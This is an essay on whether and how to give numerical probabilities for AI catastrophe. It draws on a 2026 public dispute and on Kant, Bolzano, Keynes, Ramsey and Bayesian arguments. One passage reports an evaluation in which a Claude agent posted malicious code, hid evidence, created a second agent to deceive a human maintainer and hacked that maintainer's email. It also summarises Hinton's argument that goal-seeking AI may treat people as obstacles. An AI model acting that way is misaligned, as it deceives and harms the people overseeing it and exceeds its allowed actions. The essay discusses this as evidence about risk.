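# Reporting numerical probabilities for AI catastrophe from heterogeneous evidence

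## What a probability of AI catastrophe says and what it is built from

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes state a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A person's figure is informally called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Those who give a figure draw on theoretical arguments, the behaviour of existing AI systems and the views of other experts. Philosophers, statisticians and forecasters disagree about whether such different kinds of evidence can yield one precise number, or whether a range, a rating or plain words would report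 them better.

### The dispute of September 2026

Few people outside the field had seen such figures before September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added in the same post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the time Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared the next day.

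Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, then backed a similar figure in a BBC interview. He said that a 10% chance of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark that the economist Harford (2026) highlighted in *The problem with P(doom)*. The two statements are in tension, especially because Hinton said in the same interview that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿*. Calling one figure foolish and another reasonable is already a way of estimating. Hinton seems to think that the evidence rules out some values but doesn't establish a single one.

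Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave no number. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months.

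Some critics objected to the numbers themselves. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Hinton's earlier estimate of 10 to 20% "not grounded on science" and said such predictions were hurtful. Hinton replied, in remarks reported by Constantin (2026) in *'We're creating alien beings'*, that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it. Others took Hubinger's post as a threat rather than a forecast, as Newport did in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

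### Frequency, credence, odds and calibration

Some of this quarrel comes from an ambiguity in the word "probability". One meaning is frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. In 1662 John Graunt used London parish death records to find that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute, which contrasts Graunt's figure with p(doom), points out that anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Hubinger's 10% cannot be a frequency, because we have no records of past civilisations that built superintelligence from which to count the failures.

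A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 that AI will kill everyone within a decade is about as confident of that as of drawing the one black ball at random from a bag of ten. Huang's complaint is correct if "grounded on science" means based on a frequency. A credence doesn't require a series of past cases, but that doesn't make all credences equally good.

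Odds express the same degree of belief as the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% gives odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. For 20% the odds are 1 to 4, and for 1% they are 1 to 99. Near 0% or 100%, percentages that differ only slightly can correspond to very different odds. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, the highest estimate collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That is less than one percentage point above 99%, but the odds are 9,999 to 1 rather than 99 to 1, or about 100 times higher. Moving from 10% to 20% only slightly more than doubles the odds.

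Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often such events happen. If a forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, good calibration means rain on about ten of them. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so it does not apply to a single forecast of extinction. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecast. A decade without catastrophe would be only weak evidence for a lower probability. Suppose one person had put the chance of catastrophe in that decade at 1% and another had put it at 10%. They gave the actual outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

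Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts' predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a date, then waiting to see whether it came true. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check predictions of human extinction. Forecasters can still build a track record on smaller harms from AI that people would live to observe, such as the loss of a thousand lives. But it is a large assumption that skill at predicting those harms carries over to predicting extinction.

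### Event, deadline and policy

Even as a credence, a percentage is incomplete until the speaker specifies the event, the time frame, and what they assume people will do in the meantime. Journalists have attached nearly the same numbers from Hinton to different events. In 2025 TechSpot reported that he gave 10 to 20% to AI eventually taking control away from humans. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarised an interview from the same year in which he gave 20% to catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and called such numbers gut feelings. By September 2026 Axios was citing 10 to 20% as his estimate for human extinction. Scribner described a question to Huang in which the journalist Ezra Klein used the same range for the chance of societal collapse.

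These events differ a good deal. A society can collapse and recover, and people could permanently lose control of AI but survive. Because extinction would also end human control, no one can consistently consider it more likely than loss of control. Someone who gives both the same probability has in effect ruled out a future in which people survive under machines they cannot control. Hinton probably did not mean that. In October, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) had him giving "a 1% chance it will destroy us", a month after he had called 1% foolish on the BBC. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone whether he had changed his mind or was talking about a different event.

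Christiano distinguishes losing control of AI from the deaths that could follow. He wrote in September that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". He treats the deaths as possible rather than expected, and he speaks of most people, where Hubinger speaks of all.

Forecasts with different deadlines can look different even when they imply the same annual risk. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 20% over 20 years would come to 10.6% per decade (1 − √0.80 = 0.106), which is very close to Hubinger's number, though for a broader event. Conversely, a probability with a short deadline becomes larger when extended to a decade. Christiano attached no percentage to "high", but even a 10% risk over three years would come to about 30% over ten if it continued at the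 same rate.

Assuming a constant yearly risk makes figures easier to compare, but neither Hubinger nor Hinton believes the risk is constant. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. Most of his 10% must then fall later in the decade. Hinton said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

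Speakers most often leave out the assumption about policy. Christiano's September sentence starts with "if", so it describes a conditional probability: how likely the loss of control is, supposing that people build superintelligence without better alignment. Hubinger's figure has no "if", and it has to average over the things people might do. Write C for catastrophe and S for the event that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade without better alignment. Then

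P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not-S) × P(not-S).

Two people can report the same p(doom) and still disagree about whether a company should build the system. In an invented example, both think catastrophe is impossible without S. The first gives S a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is a 20% chance that catastrophe would follow. The second gives S a probability of only 0.1 but is certain that catastrophe would follow. Both arrive at a p(doom) of 10%, but they would judge the company's decision differently, because the first thinks building the system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the second thinks it makes catastrophe certain.

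The average also changes with policy. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. If warnings like Hubinger's helped to pass an effective ban, they would lower the probability that Hubinger had announced. A lower figure later would not show that the first was wrong.

### Arguments, observations and testimony

A ground is anything that counts for or against a claim. The grounds for these figures are of three kinds: theoretical, empirical and testimonial.

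Hinton's argument about subgoals is theoretical. It holds that an AI system given a goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Whatever the goal, a system will usually do better at it by staying switched on and controlling more resources. People can switch it off, and they want the resources for other things, so a system that plans well enough may come to treat them as an obstacle even if nobody gave it a hostile instruction. The argument describes how a catastrophe could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. How much it should raise anyone's credence depends on whether future systems will plan over long periods in pursuit of a goal, and on whether training can make them reliably restrained.

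Observed misbehaviour is one empirical ground for a probability of catastrophe. In Toronto, Christiano described an example from an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent, a version of the model that acts on its own over many steps, posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, but a human maintainer stood in its way. Field reports that the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue that the request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email.

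The episode supports one premise of the theoretical argument fairly directly, since a system with a harmless-sounding task treated a person as an obstacle and deceived them. It doesn't bear on other premises. A single case can't show how often such behavior occurs, and tricking one maintainer is far from taking control of a society. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

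The third kind of ground is testimony. For example, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, has said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger's 10% is also testimony for everyone except Hubinger, who reached it as a conclusion. The medians of expert surveys summarize testimony from many people.

Expert opinions often rest on arguments and observations that the listener already knows, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone who has accepted the argument about subgoals, and then raises their probability again because Hinton is worried, may be counting that argument twice. Hubinger's figure was also already in the news when Hinton endorsed 10%, so their two statements are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Testimony can still add new evidence. As Axios points out, people inside the companies see models that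 the public has not seen, and their alarm may be the only evidence outsiders have of what they saw.

Critics suspect a commercial motive, since warning about a product can also advertise its power, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That suspicion fits Coxon, who had just resigned, less well than it fits those who stayed. In either case, a listener has to judge the witness as well as the claim, which is different from checking a premise or counting incidents. Testimony, arguments and incident counts are heterogeneous evidence because they differ in kind and have no obvious common unit.

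### Three questions in one dispute

Huang and Hinton appear to be arguing about whether 10% is a respectable probability for AI catastrophe. Their argument combines three questions, and a person can answer them differently without contradiction.

One question is how precise a probability a perfectly careful reasoner could derive from the available evidence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence does not single out one probability for a catastrophe without precedent. A commenter on the essay adds that unlimited computing power would not help, because it cannot supply missing data. Huang addresses the same question when he says that the 10% is not grounded on research.

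Whether a rational person must have a precise credence is debatable. If the evidence leaves every probability between 2% and 40% open, one could still argue that a person who has to act must settle on a single value to avoid inconsistency. One could also argue that the person's credence should cover the whole range. We can't tell from Hubinger's post whether he has a precise credence himself, since ">10%" is a lower limit and is compatible with both 11% and 90%.

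Whether to report a precise number depends on the audience and on what the number is for. A person with a credence of exactly 0.12 might still say "a serious risk" in public to avoid making a guess sound like a measurement. Someone with no settled credence might say "10%" and mean only that the uncertainty is enormous, which is how Axios describes the usage inside AI laboratories. People outside the laboratories hear the figure as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave it before take-off. Harford accepts that there are serious conversations to have about regulating AI and preventing it from killing everyone, but asks whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start them.

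## Kant's argument that unlike grounds can be weighed but not counted

According to a handbook of logic published in 1800 under Immanuel Kant's name, a numerical probability is possible only where all the grounds are of one kind, as they are in a game of chance. Grounds of different kinds have no common unit, so a person can weigh them against each other but cannot count them. If this is right, the evidence about AI catastrophe can support neither Hubinger's 10% nor a reassuring 0.1%.

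Kant lectured on logic for about forty years from a textbook by Georg Friedrich Meier and filled his copy with notes. In old age he let his former student Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche turn them into a manual, the *Logic*. John Richardson, who translated it into English in 1819, called it a posthumous work and thanked Jäsche for faithfully publishing Kant's manuscript. Both descriptions are misleading, because Kant was still alive when it appeared (he died in 1804) and left no finished manuscript. Jäsche selected and ordered the notes, and probably filled gaps from students' transcripts. One much-quoted passage, on how people form concepts, has no counterpart in Kant's surviving notes, so a single phrase in the section on probability should not carry much weight. The section's starting point, that probable knowledge is an imperfect approximation to certainty, is safer to rely on because it belongs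 to the material Kant taught from. *Kant on the Feeling of Certainty* (Mileti Nardo, 2025) explains that Meier had already treated probable knowledge this way.

### Probability and plausibility

Kant distinguishes two ways of believing something on grounds that fall short of proof. To judge probability, a person compares the grounds they have with the grounds that would be sufficient for certainty. To judge plausibility, which Richardson translated as "verisimilitude", they compare their grounds only with the grounds for the opposite.

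Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Certainty of winning would take all 100 tickets, so someone who holds 60 has 60/100 of what certainty requires. Kant says probability must always have a scale, which here is the total of 100 tickets. From that total, the ticket holder can work out that everyone else together has at most 40, so the grounds for expecting to win are greater than any opposing grounds could be. Without a scale, the grounds may only be greater than the opposing grounds that have come up so far. This is why Kant treats probability as objective and plausibility as a measure of persuasion.

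In a murder trial, the prosecution may have a motive, a bloodstained coat and a witness who saw the accused near the house, while the defence has a friend who provides an alibi. The jurors can find the prosecution's case much stronger, but they can't say what fraction of certainty they have reached. They don't know how much evidence exists in total, and a new witness could change their minds. Nobody knows how to measure a motive and a bloodstain in the same unit, either. Kant thinks a provisional judgement of this sort is useful, even indispensable, for guiding an investigation, but not enough for a conviction, which requires the judge to know that the accused is guilty.

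Unlike us, Kant reserves the word "probability" for grounds that amount to more than half of certainty, so he would not call a 10% chance of catastrophe a probability. His argument doesn't depend on this restriction, because someone with ten lottery tickets also has a definite ratio.

### Weights without a stamp

Kant writes that people number grounds that are alike but have to "ponder" unlike ones, in the old sense of weighing them. He explains that with unlike grounds, "the weights, so to say, are not all stamped". An official stamp on a merchant's weight certified that it was a true pound. A merchant could still put unstamped weights in both pans of a balance and see which side was heavier, but couldn't tell a customer how many pounds were on either side.

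The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability is the ratio of the grounds someone has to the grounds that would be sufficient for certainty.
2. Two quantities have a ratio only if a common unit measures both.
3. Only grounds of the same kind have a common unit.
4. So grounds of different kinds yield no probability. They allow only a comparison between the case for a claim and the case against it.

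Kant still thought unlike grounds could be used to grade theories, even without a scale. A few pages later, he prefers Copernicus's astronomy to Tycho Brahe's because Tycho, unlike Copernicus, had to keep adding hypotheses. He also writes that a hypothesis is more probable the more consequences follow from it, and that it can come close to certainty if it explains everything observed so far. By his own definition he should have said "more plausible", since he admits that nobody can list all the consequences of a hypothesis, and so there is no total to measure against. Perhaps Kant or Jäsche used "probable" loosely.

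The weakest premise is that only grounds of the same kind have a common unit. Kant allows jurors to compare a bloodstain with an alibi by estimating the effect of each on the mind, after removing whatever hinders fair judgement. But this puts all grounds on a single dimension, persuasive force. A merchant who can compare unstamped stones can also make a set of weights, by choosing one stone as the unit and counting how many copies of it balance a load. A juror could try something similar by asking whether the accused's guilt is more or less credible than drawing a black ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are black. Bayesians do this with the likelihood ratio as the common unit for all evidence. To resist them, a follower of Kant has to show that the comparison with the urn sometimes has no answer.

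### The argument applied to AI catastrophe

Kant had philosophical questions in mind, so applying his argument to AI extends it. The first difficulty is that nobody can list everything that would settle the future of AI, whereas a lottery organiser can state the total number of tickets. To be certain of an AI catastrophe within ten years, one would have to establish at least that somebody will build a capable enough system, that it will pursue goals in conflict with ours, and that nobody will stop it in time. Much of this depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made.

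Hubinger could fairly object that his 10% is a credence, not a claim to have a tenth of a proof. Forecasters give probabilities for elections without knowing what would make the result certain, and they can be well calibrated. This is a strong objection to defining probability as a ratio of grounds, but it doesn't explain what in the evidence makes 10% a better credence than 3% or 30%. An election forecaster can justify a number with polls and past results, but a follower of Kant would say that no such justification is possible when the grounds have no common unit.

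The grounds in the AI dispute are unlike in Kant's sense. They include the argument about subgoals, the Claude agent's deception of a maintainer and Marks's remark about senior employees. Nobody has a common unit for measuring their strength. Counting them would be a mistake, since six reasons for alarm and four for calm don't add up to a 60% chance of catastrophe.

Some of the evidence does come in equal units. If evaluators ran the same test 200 times and an agent deceived them in 30 runs, 15% would be a reasonable probability of deception in the next run. To get from that to a probability of catastrophe, we'd need an argument about what more capable systems would do with the same tendency, and a view of who will deploy them and how carefully. Those are different kinds of grounds, and we can't calculate them from the test results.

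Testimony is harder to classify. Kant holds that believing a capable and honest witness differs neither in kind nor in degree from relying on one's own experience. In matters of pure reasoning, he thinks authority should count for nothing, because what someone said matters there and who said it does not. On this view, AI company employees' reports of what they have seen belong with the observations, while Hinton's endorsement of the argument about subgoals adds nothing to it. That seems too strict for listeners who cannot assess the argument and have to rely on someone who can. Kant does allow people to accept mathematical truths on testimony, because errors in mathematics are rare or easy to discover, but arguments about superintelligence have no comparable check.

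Without a number, people can still say that the Claude episode made catastrophe more credible, or that the case for surviving the decade is stronger than the case against. But these comparisons leave out most of the dispute. Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and a sceptic who puts it at one in ten thousand both think survival is more likely. Comparing a claim with its opposite therefore can't separate them, although the gap between their estimates matters enormously for policy. Separating them requires comparing the danger with something else, such as a risk whose size we know.

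### Betting one ducat or ten

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A824/B852), Kant seems to allow a measure of belief after all. He calls betting the usual test of whether people firmly believe what they assert. A man may speak as though he could not be wrong, then hesitate when offered a bet. He may be willing to stake one ducat on his conviction but not ten, and if he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he becomes more doubtful still. Kant concludes that practical belief of this kind has a degree, which may be large or small according to the interests at stake.

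This need not conflict with the *Logic*. A bet tests how firmly a person believes something, whereas the ratio in the *Logic* concerns how good the grounds are. Two gamblers with the same evidence may be willing to risk different sums. Kant also mentions betting in the *Logic*, where a bettor needs comparatively sufficient reasons and someone who swears an oath needs absolutely sufficient ones. Comparatively sufficient reasons seem very similar to the grounds of a plausible claim.

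Kant's bet in ducats does not yield a probability, because he varies the sum without specifying the odds. A man who will risk one ducat to win one presumably thinks he is at least as likely to be right as wrong. If he then refuses to risk ten to win ten, he may have reconsidered, or he may be unable to afford the loss. To get a probability from his choices, one would have to vary the odds and keep the sums small, as theorists did in the twentieth century.

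The Bohemian philosopher and mathematician Bernard Bolzano, in *Wissenschaftlehre* ("Theory of Science", 1837), gave a clearer account of why the stakes matter. He measured a danger by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. When making ordinary plans, a healthy person can ignore the possibility of dying before tomorrow, but they have a duty to consider it if their sudden death would do great harm, even though the probability of death is the same in both cases. By this account, Kant's gambler may believe his claim just as firmly when the bet is ten ducats as when it is one, and refuse the larger bet because he has more to lose.

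An ordinary bet would be a poor test of how firmly someone expects human extinction, since they could not collect if they won. People can stake other things, such as their careers. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence of a firm belief in the danger, but not of how good the grounds for that belief were.

### Bolzano's reply and Cournot's philosophical probability

By the time Bolzano wrote, the division between countable and uncountable grounds had become common in books on logic. Johann Kiesewetter, a pupil of Kant, taught that nobody can calculate the probability of an opinion, because the grounds for and against it are unlike one another. In the third note to §317, Bolzano agrees that we can calculate only some probabilities, but he says the division is often "very subjective and wavering".

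He does not elaborate, but he may mean that whether someone can calculate a probability depends on what that person knows, so the probabilities people can calculate change as they learn more. The risk to a merchant ship was a matter of judgement until insurers kept records of losses. Similarly, people once had to guess how often a chatbot would follow a harmful instruction, and evaluators now count how often it does.

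Bolzano cares more about whether the premises determine a probability at all. He understood probability as a relation between claims, roughly the share of the cases allowed by the premises in which the conclusion is also true. If the conclusion is true in all of those cases, it follows from the premises, and if it is true in none, it is incompatible with the premises. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* describes deducibility and incompatibility as the two limits of conditional probability. The premise that an urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones determines the probability of drawing black, but the premise that it holds some of each does not, even though the balls are grounds of the same kind.

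That example counts against Kant's distinction. Like grounds can leave a probability undetermined, and nothing in Bolzano's definition prevents unlike grounds from determining one. Bolzano suspected that the logicians who talked about like and unlike grounds may have had his own distinction in mind without being clearly aware of it. On his approach, the question about AI catastrophe is whether the evidence leaves only one value open for its probability, however many kinds of evidence there are.

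He adds in §318 that we assert neither a claim nor its negation if the premises leave its probability undetermined. We do much the same when the premises give a probability of exactly one half, so the two cases look alike to an outside observer. But someone who knows that half the balls in an urn are black has a definite probability to work with, unlike someone who has no idea of the mixture.

Jakob Friedrich Fries, a follower of Kant, kept the distinction between mathematical and philosophical probability in an 1842 book. A year later the French mathematician and economist Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, also called probabilities "philosophical" when they cannot be reduced to a count of chances. If an astronomer's observations all lie close to a simple curve, the astronomer has good reason to believe that the curve expresses a law, because the fit would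 otherwise be a surprising coincidence. But nobody can list all the curves that the observations might have followed, so there are no cases to count. Similarly, the behaviour of the Claude agent makes the argument about subgoals more credible, but not by any definite amount.

In *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), the historian of statistics Oscar Sheynin suggests that Cournot's philosophical probabilities resemble expert estimates, which statisticians now know how to treat. Once experts have given their p(doom) estimates, a statistician can average them or measure how widely they vary. But the average does not show whether each expert had any good basis for choosing one number over another.

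### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes regarded a probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He thought this relation has a numerical value only in special cases, chiefly where the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. In other cases, he thought, we can sometimes rank two probabilities without being able to measure the difference, and sometimes we can't even rank them. On this last point he differed from Kant, who had allowed a comparison of unlike grounds in general.

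Keynes gives the example of a walker who sees black clouds while the barometer is high. He argues that on some occasions rain is not more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not, and that it is then rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and waste no time on the debate. He also imagines three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is larger, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. He thinks the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer.

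Keynes pictured probabilities as points on several paths that all run from impossibility to certainty. We can rank two points only if they lie on the same path. We can always do so when somebody adds a favourable fact to the existing evidence for a conclusion. Anyone who thinks the Claude episode is evidence of the danger can therefore say that catastrophe is more probable than before. The same person might be unable to say whether AI or an engineered pandemic is more likely to end humanity, because the evidence about the two is so different.

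Keynes argued that although insurers put a number on almost any risk, the number is a limit on the probability and not its value, because an underwriter only needs a premium that exceeds the risk. In August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's of London quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson's election as US president, 30% for William Taft's and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt's. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10% whichever candidate won, without having an opinion about the result. Keynes could likewise accept Hubinger's ">10%" as a meaningful limit even if there is no exact figure behind it.

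Keynes found a different way of getting a number in an English court case, *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). A woman had reached the last 50 in a newspaper's beauty contest, which offered 12 prizes, but the organiser did not give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. The court had to value her lost chance. The result would have depended on the organiser's taste, and she had come first in her district, which improved her chance by an unknown amount. One of the appeal judges took the average, 12 in 50, or about one in four. Keynes called this rough justice, because it produces a number by ignoring part of the evidence. Anyone who derives a probability of AI catastrophe from the record of past technologies similarly counts past cases and ignores whatever is peculiar to AI.

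In a review of Keynes's book, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who assigns a mountain hidden in mist "a non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. If the comparison is fair, Keynes concluded that a probability had no numerical value only because he did not know the value.

Keynes could have answered the objection that a numerical probability exists even when we can't find it, just as a mountain has a height even when no one can see it. If a probability is a relation between a conclusion and the evidence we have, then learning more gives us different evidence, and with it a different probability, rather than revealing a number that was there all along. This answer depends on the existence of such logical relations, which Ramsey came to deny. It also has little force against someone who thinks of probability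 as a credence and proposes to find the number by asking what odds a person would accept.

Numbers can still bound a probability that has no exact value. Keynes describes how people imagine two simpler arguments that resemble the real one and have definite probabilities, and then judge that the real one falls between them. Credal sets are the modern form of this idea. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, treats non-numerical probabilities as the most enduring message of Keynes's book for decision theory.

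### Weight of evidence

Two people can give the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight, which is a different idea from Kant's weighing of one side against the other. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of both. A new piece of relevant evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

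Keynes illustrates this with two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the evidence about the first urn has more weight. Similarly, someone who has just heard of AI catastrophe and someone who has studied it for ten years may both put its probability at 10%, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whose estimate it is.

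Keynes thought that the weight of evidence, like probability, is often impossible to measure or even to rank. If he was right, forecasters often can't report weight as a second number. We can rank two bodies of evidence about the same claim if one contains everything in the other plus something else relevant. An Anthropic employee who knows all the published research and some unpublished test results has weightier evidence than an outsider who knows only the published research. But if a computer scientist and a historian of technology know quite different things, there may be no way to rank their evidence by weight.

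Greater weight does not always narrow an estimate either. Keynes gives the example of a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9, until further evidence leaves only 5, 8 and 9. We then know more, but the remaining values are more spread out. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive could widen in a similar way if new results made both an early date and a very late one more credible than the dates in between. So a wide range does not by itself show that the forecaster has little evidence.

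Keynes was unsure how much weight matters in practice. He thought it plausible that a decision should take account of weight as well as probability, but he had difficulty thinking of a clear example. When we know little and can learn more, it may be best to do so before acting. But at some point more information is no longer worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding when. The difficulty is greater with AI, because some of the most informative evidence would come from building the systems people are worried about.

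## The case for a single number

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, thought that the strength of a belief has a numerical value even when it is hard to discern. He treated a belief as a disposition to act and measured its strength by the bets a person would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the same approach. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. If someone would as soon buy the ticket as sell it at 10 cents, their credence in the claim is 0.10. The method works the same way whether they arrived at that price from an argument, a set of test results or a friend's opinion.

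### Bets that guarantee a loss

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths by 2030, and a 95% chance that it won't. They would consider 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens, and 95 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 5 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker could have guaranteed a profit by buying the tickets from them instead.

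A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that a bookmaker can construct one against anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no probability is below 0, that certainties have probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. So someone who gives 10% to extinction, 10% to survival under AI control and 15% to "one or the other" breaks the third axiom. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called such credences coherent.

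The Dutch book is better read as exposing an inconsistency, which is how both Ramsey and de Finetti understood it. The person in the example has valued a guaranteed dollar at $1.05. The theorem doesn't show that incoherent people will lose money, because they can refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker who took the wrong side of each bet would hand them a guaranteed profit. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated it as a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility. On that view, it doesn't matter whether anyone can find the figure 0.10 by introspection.

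However, the Dutch book argument assumes that people have precise credences. The philosopher Hajek explicitly assumes that a person with a given credence is indifferent between buying and selling at the matching price. Someone else might buy the disaster ticket only at 5 cents or less and sell it only at 20 cents or more. If they would buy the opposite ticket at up to 80 cents and sell it at 95 cents or more, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them. The argument therefore shows that anyone who has a single price for each bet must have coherent prices, but not that they must have a single price.

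A defender of precise credences can point out that people often have to act, and that doing nothing is also a choice. But one choice shows only that a person's credence is above or below some threshold. To reveal an exact number, they would have to be ready to accept or decline a bet at any price.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

The accuracy argument reaches a similar conclusion without involving money. It requires a rule for scoring credences, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave the disaster a 10% probability scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

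Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster whose real credence is 10% and who reports 10% expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting 5% to sound calmer would worsen the expected score to 0.0925, and reporting 20% to sound more alarmed would worsen it to 0.10.

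It also penalises incoherence. With the earlier credences of 10% and 95%, the scores for the two claims add up to 1.7125 if the disaster happens and 0.0125 if it doesn't. The coherent credences 7.5% and 92.5% would give totals of 1.71125 and 0.01125, which are slightly better in both cases. The person could therefore know before the outcome that their credences were less accurate than they might be. For every incoherent pair, some coherent pair does better in both cases, and no other pair does better than a coherent one in both cases. This is helpful for forecasts of extinction, because the comparison doesn't require anyone to survive to score them.

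But like the Dutch book argument, this one assumes that credences are already numbers, and it gives no reason to prefer one coherent set over another. Credences of 10% for catastrophe and 90% against are coherent, and so are credences of 0.01% and 99.99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that, apart from certainties and impossibilities, the axioms are "silent regarding the initial assignment of probabilities".

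Laplace and others tried to fill this gap by giving each possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference. For AI, the result depends on how we list the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe gets 50%. If it is "extinction", "survival without control" and "survival with control", the first two are both catastrophes and together get 67%. So the rule doesn't give Hubinger or a sceptic a single starting probability.

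### Likelihood ratios as a common unit

Coherence does settle how a starting credence combines with evidence, and this gives Bayesians their answer to Kant's demand for a common unit. Let C be the claim that a catastrophe will happen and E a piece of evidence. The probability of C given E is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. If we write the same for not-C and divide one by the other, the probability of E cancels out, which leaves

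P(C given E) / P(not-C given E) = [P(C) / P(not-C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)].

The left side is the odds of catastrophe after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 means the evidence is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is if no catastrophe is coming. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of catastrophe, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

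E can be anything that might have turned out otherwise, such as a test result, a resignation, or the fact that an argument has survived ten years of criticism. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can add up unlike grounds, which Kant said we couldn't do.

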